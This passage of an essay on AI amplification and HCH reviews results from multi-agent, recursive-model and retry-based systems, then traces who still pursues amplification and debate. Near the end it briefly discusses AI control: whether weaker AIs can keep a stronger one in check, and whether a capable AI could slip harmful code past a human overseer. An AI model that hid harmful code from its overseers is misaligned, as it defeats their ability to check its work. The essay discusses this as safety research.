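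Teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This is a rough rule, because the statistical model behind it explained only 37% of the variation, and one kind of team did slightly better than a single agent that already completed 63% of the office tasks. The pattern fits the purpose of amplification, which is to answer questions that one copy of the model can't. But as models improve, splitting will stop helping on more tasks.

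Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread by estimating the extra work that coordination failures caused. The estimate was 17.2 for agents whose answers went straight into the final result and 4.4 for teams with a central agent that checked the answers first. The difference in finished work was much smaller, with teams failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The direction of the difference still supports having one reader at each level check subanswers before using them, as the person does in amplification.

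Total token use can also grow faster than the number of agents in a team. In experiments on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

### Models that call themselves

Some systems are closer in structure to HCH because the same model can appear at every level. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that can pause, pass a question to a fresh copy of itself, add the copy's answer to its own text and continue, and the copy can do the same. As with HCH, the definition gives no answer if the chain of calls never ends. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which each copy receives only its own part of the text and returns only its answer. This is essentially weak HCH with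 a language model in place of the person.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, applied decomposition to texts too long for a model to read reliably. The system stores the text outside the model, and the model writes short programs to look at parts of the text and send pieces to other copies. In the tests below, "depth" is the number of levels of copies the model could use. When the main model was GPT-5, the copies were of a smaller model, GPT-5-mini.

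| Score out of 100 | Model alone | Programs but no copies | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, comparing pairs of entries in a long list | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, same task | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5, questions about a large body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, same task | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

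Much of the improvement came from letting the model write programs, even without delegation. Delegation also helped GPT-5 a good deal on the first task, and helped more with each level of delegation. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, made many mistakes in its programs, and deeper levels gave it more chances to make them. Its score on questions about code fell with every level.

On the first task, GPT-5 cost an average of 16 cents per question working alone and 39 cents at depth 3, so the higher score cost only 23 cents more per question. The median run with copies cost less than the median run without them, but a few runs raised the average by continuing for a long time without finding an answer.

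The most relevant result for amplification is that people's knowledge of how to divide a problem still helped a capable model a lot, at least on problems whose structure they understood. On a set of problems made up of many dependent parts, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could call copies of itself, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints on how to divide the problems. In mathematics, calling copies without hints lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and adding hints raised it to 32.0%.

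Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 selected records of a larger model working in this way. The small model's scores on four unrelated long-text tasks rose by a median of 28%, and it worked more than three times as fast. It learned to divide tasks, much as H′ learned from transcripts in 2018, but it didn't learn to give the combined answer in one pass, so the system still had to call copies for every question.

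Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of this work with two other models and got less encouraging results. On a task that required sorting and counting entries in a long list, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% alone, 42.1% with one level of copies, and 33.7% with two. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60.0% with one level, and 55.0% with two. Each test used 20 questions and was run once. Wang's notes also mention an early run in which DeepSeek scored zero because it put correct answers in the wrong format, so some of its gain may be unrelated to reasoning.

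The time taken is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek alone took 3.6 seconds to find a phrase hidden in a long text and was right every time, but with two levels of copies it took 344.5 seconds and was right 70% of the time. When one question was about the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text, the system answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which the text didn't contain. A copy far down the tree had evidently lost the context of the question, as people did when they weren't told the purpose of a subtask.

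### Trying again instead of splitting

Developers can also use extra computation to make several attempts at the whole task. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, try to fix each bug in a set of software bugs eight times. A single attempt succeeded 67.0% of the time, and at least one of the eight succeeded on 79.0% of the bugs. AI critics then discarded flawed attempts and compared the rest in pairs. The attempts the system chose were correct 76.4% of the time.

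This needs no decomposition, and on this task it recovered most of the available gain. A developer could train the next model on the chosen attempts, which would be amplification and distillation in a broad sense. But more attempts only make a correct answer more likely to appear, not easier to recognise. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave another model more information about the surrounding code, the share of the available gain that it recovered rose from 24% to 40%. For a question about economic policy, recognising the best of eight answers may be the hard part. Splitting the question might then be more useful for judging answers than for producing them, and Ought used decomposition to judge answers in its later experiments.

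### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

A large group of agents recently produced an impressive result in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof that smooth solutions to the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 agents found the answer in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

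If all the agents worked throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, or 440 working years. This is less than a third of the labour in the HCH tree of twelve million people, but each agent could work for days rather than 15 minutes. The number of agents doesn't show how much they relied on decomposition, because they could have proved separate parts of the argument or tried many whole approaches and kept the one that worked.

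However the work was divided, a program could check every step of the proof, which OpenAI published in the language Lean. Answers to policy questions can't be checked this way. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant, but the soundness of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. An agent could therefore pursue an idea that no overseer understood and still find out whether it worked. Byrnes expects a copied overseer to obstruct this kind of progress.

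Like amplification, these systems give parts of a problem to copies and combine the results. They are good evidence that a group of copies can do more than one copy, especially when the parts are independent. They provide much less evidence about the safety case for HCH, in which people decide how to split questions and training teaches the model to follow their judgement. In most of these systems, the model chooses the split, guided by any advice people have written into its instructions. Any training usually relies on an outside measure of success, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. Most of these systems also keep calling copies for every question instead of distilling the result.

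### Who still pursues the proposal

By 2023, research on amplification and debate had become less visible, and a participant in the discussion of OpenAI's plans asked whether obfuscated arguments had discouraged people. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, answered that the company still planned to pursue these methods. He had never seen a good reason to expect them to work for AIs of unlimited ability, but he didn't expect obfuscated arguments to become an obstacle for some time in the tasks he cared about most, such as alignment research. He thought interest had fallen partly because people were tired of toy tasks and human-only experiments, while language models were not yet good enough for much beyond writing critiques.

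Christiano agreed that obfuscated arguments were not yet a practical problem. But he doubted that either method would keep working indefinitely without a major new idea, and he had turned his own research to finding one. He described decomposition as a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the leading laboratories. His main regret was working on it too early, with GPT-3.

He also noted that OpenAI's plan, unlike his own, depended on whether a team of weaker AIs could keep a stronger one in check, not on whether HCH was good. Leike asked whether a capable AI could slip harmful code past a person helped by an equally capable AI trained to find the flaws. Many of the same techniques are useful for both plans, but a laboratory that follows Leike's does not need to show that a tree of people would give wise answers.

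Work since then has mostly taken up parts of the original proposal. Researchers have produced a version of debate that is less vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, tested whether people can supervise an AI by answering subtasks, and trained models on answers the models had assembled from their own subanswers. The UK's AI Security Institute considers it an open question how far decomposition can help with the hardest safety research. Companies have a commercial reason to get better at splitting tasks whether or not it makes their systems safer. In 2023, Christiano wrote that everyone is naturally interested in finding a way to turn computation into better thinking without compromising alignment. Safety researchers might therefore leave the work to others. He still thought it reasonable for them to push it sooner and harder than would otherwise happen, because he considered success at it a major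 factor in whether AI kills us, but he accepted that people could reasonably disagree.
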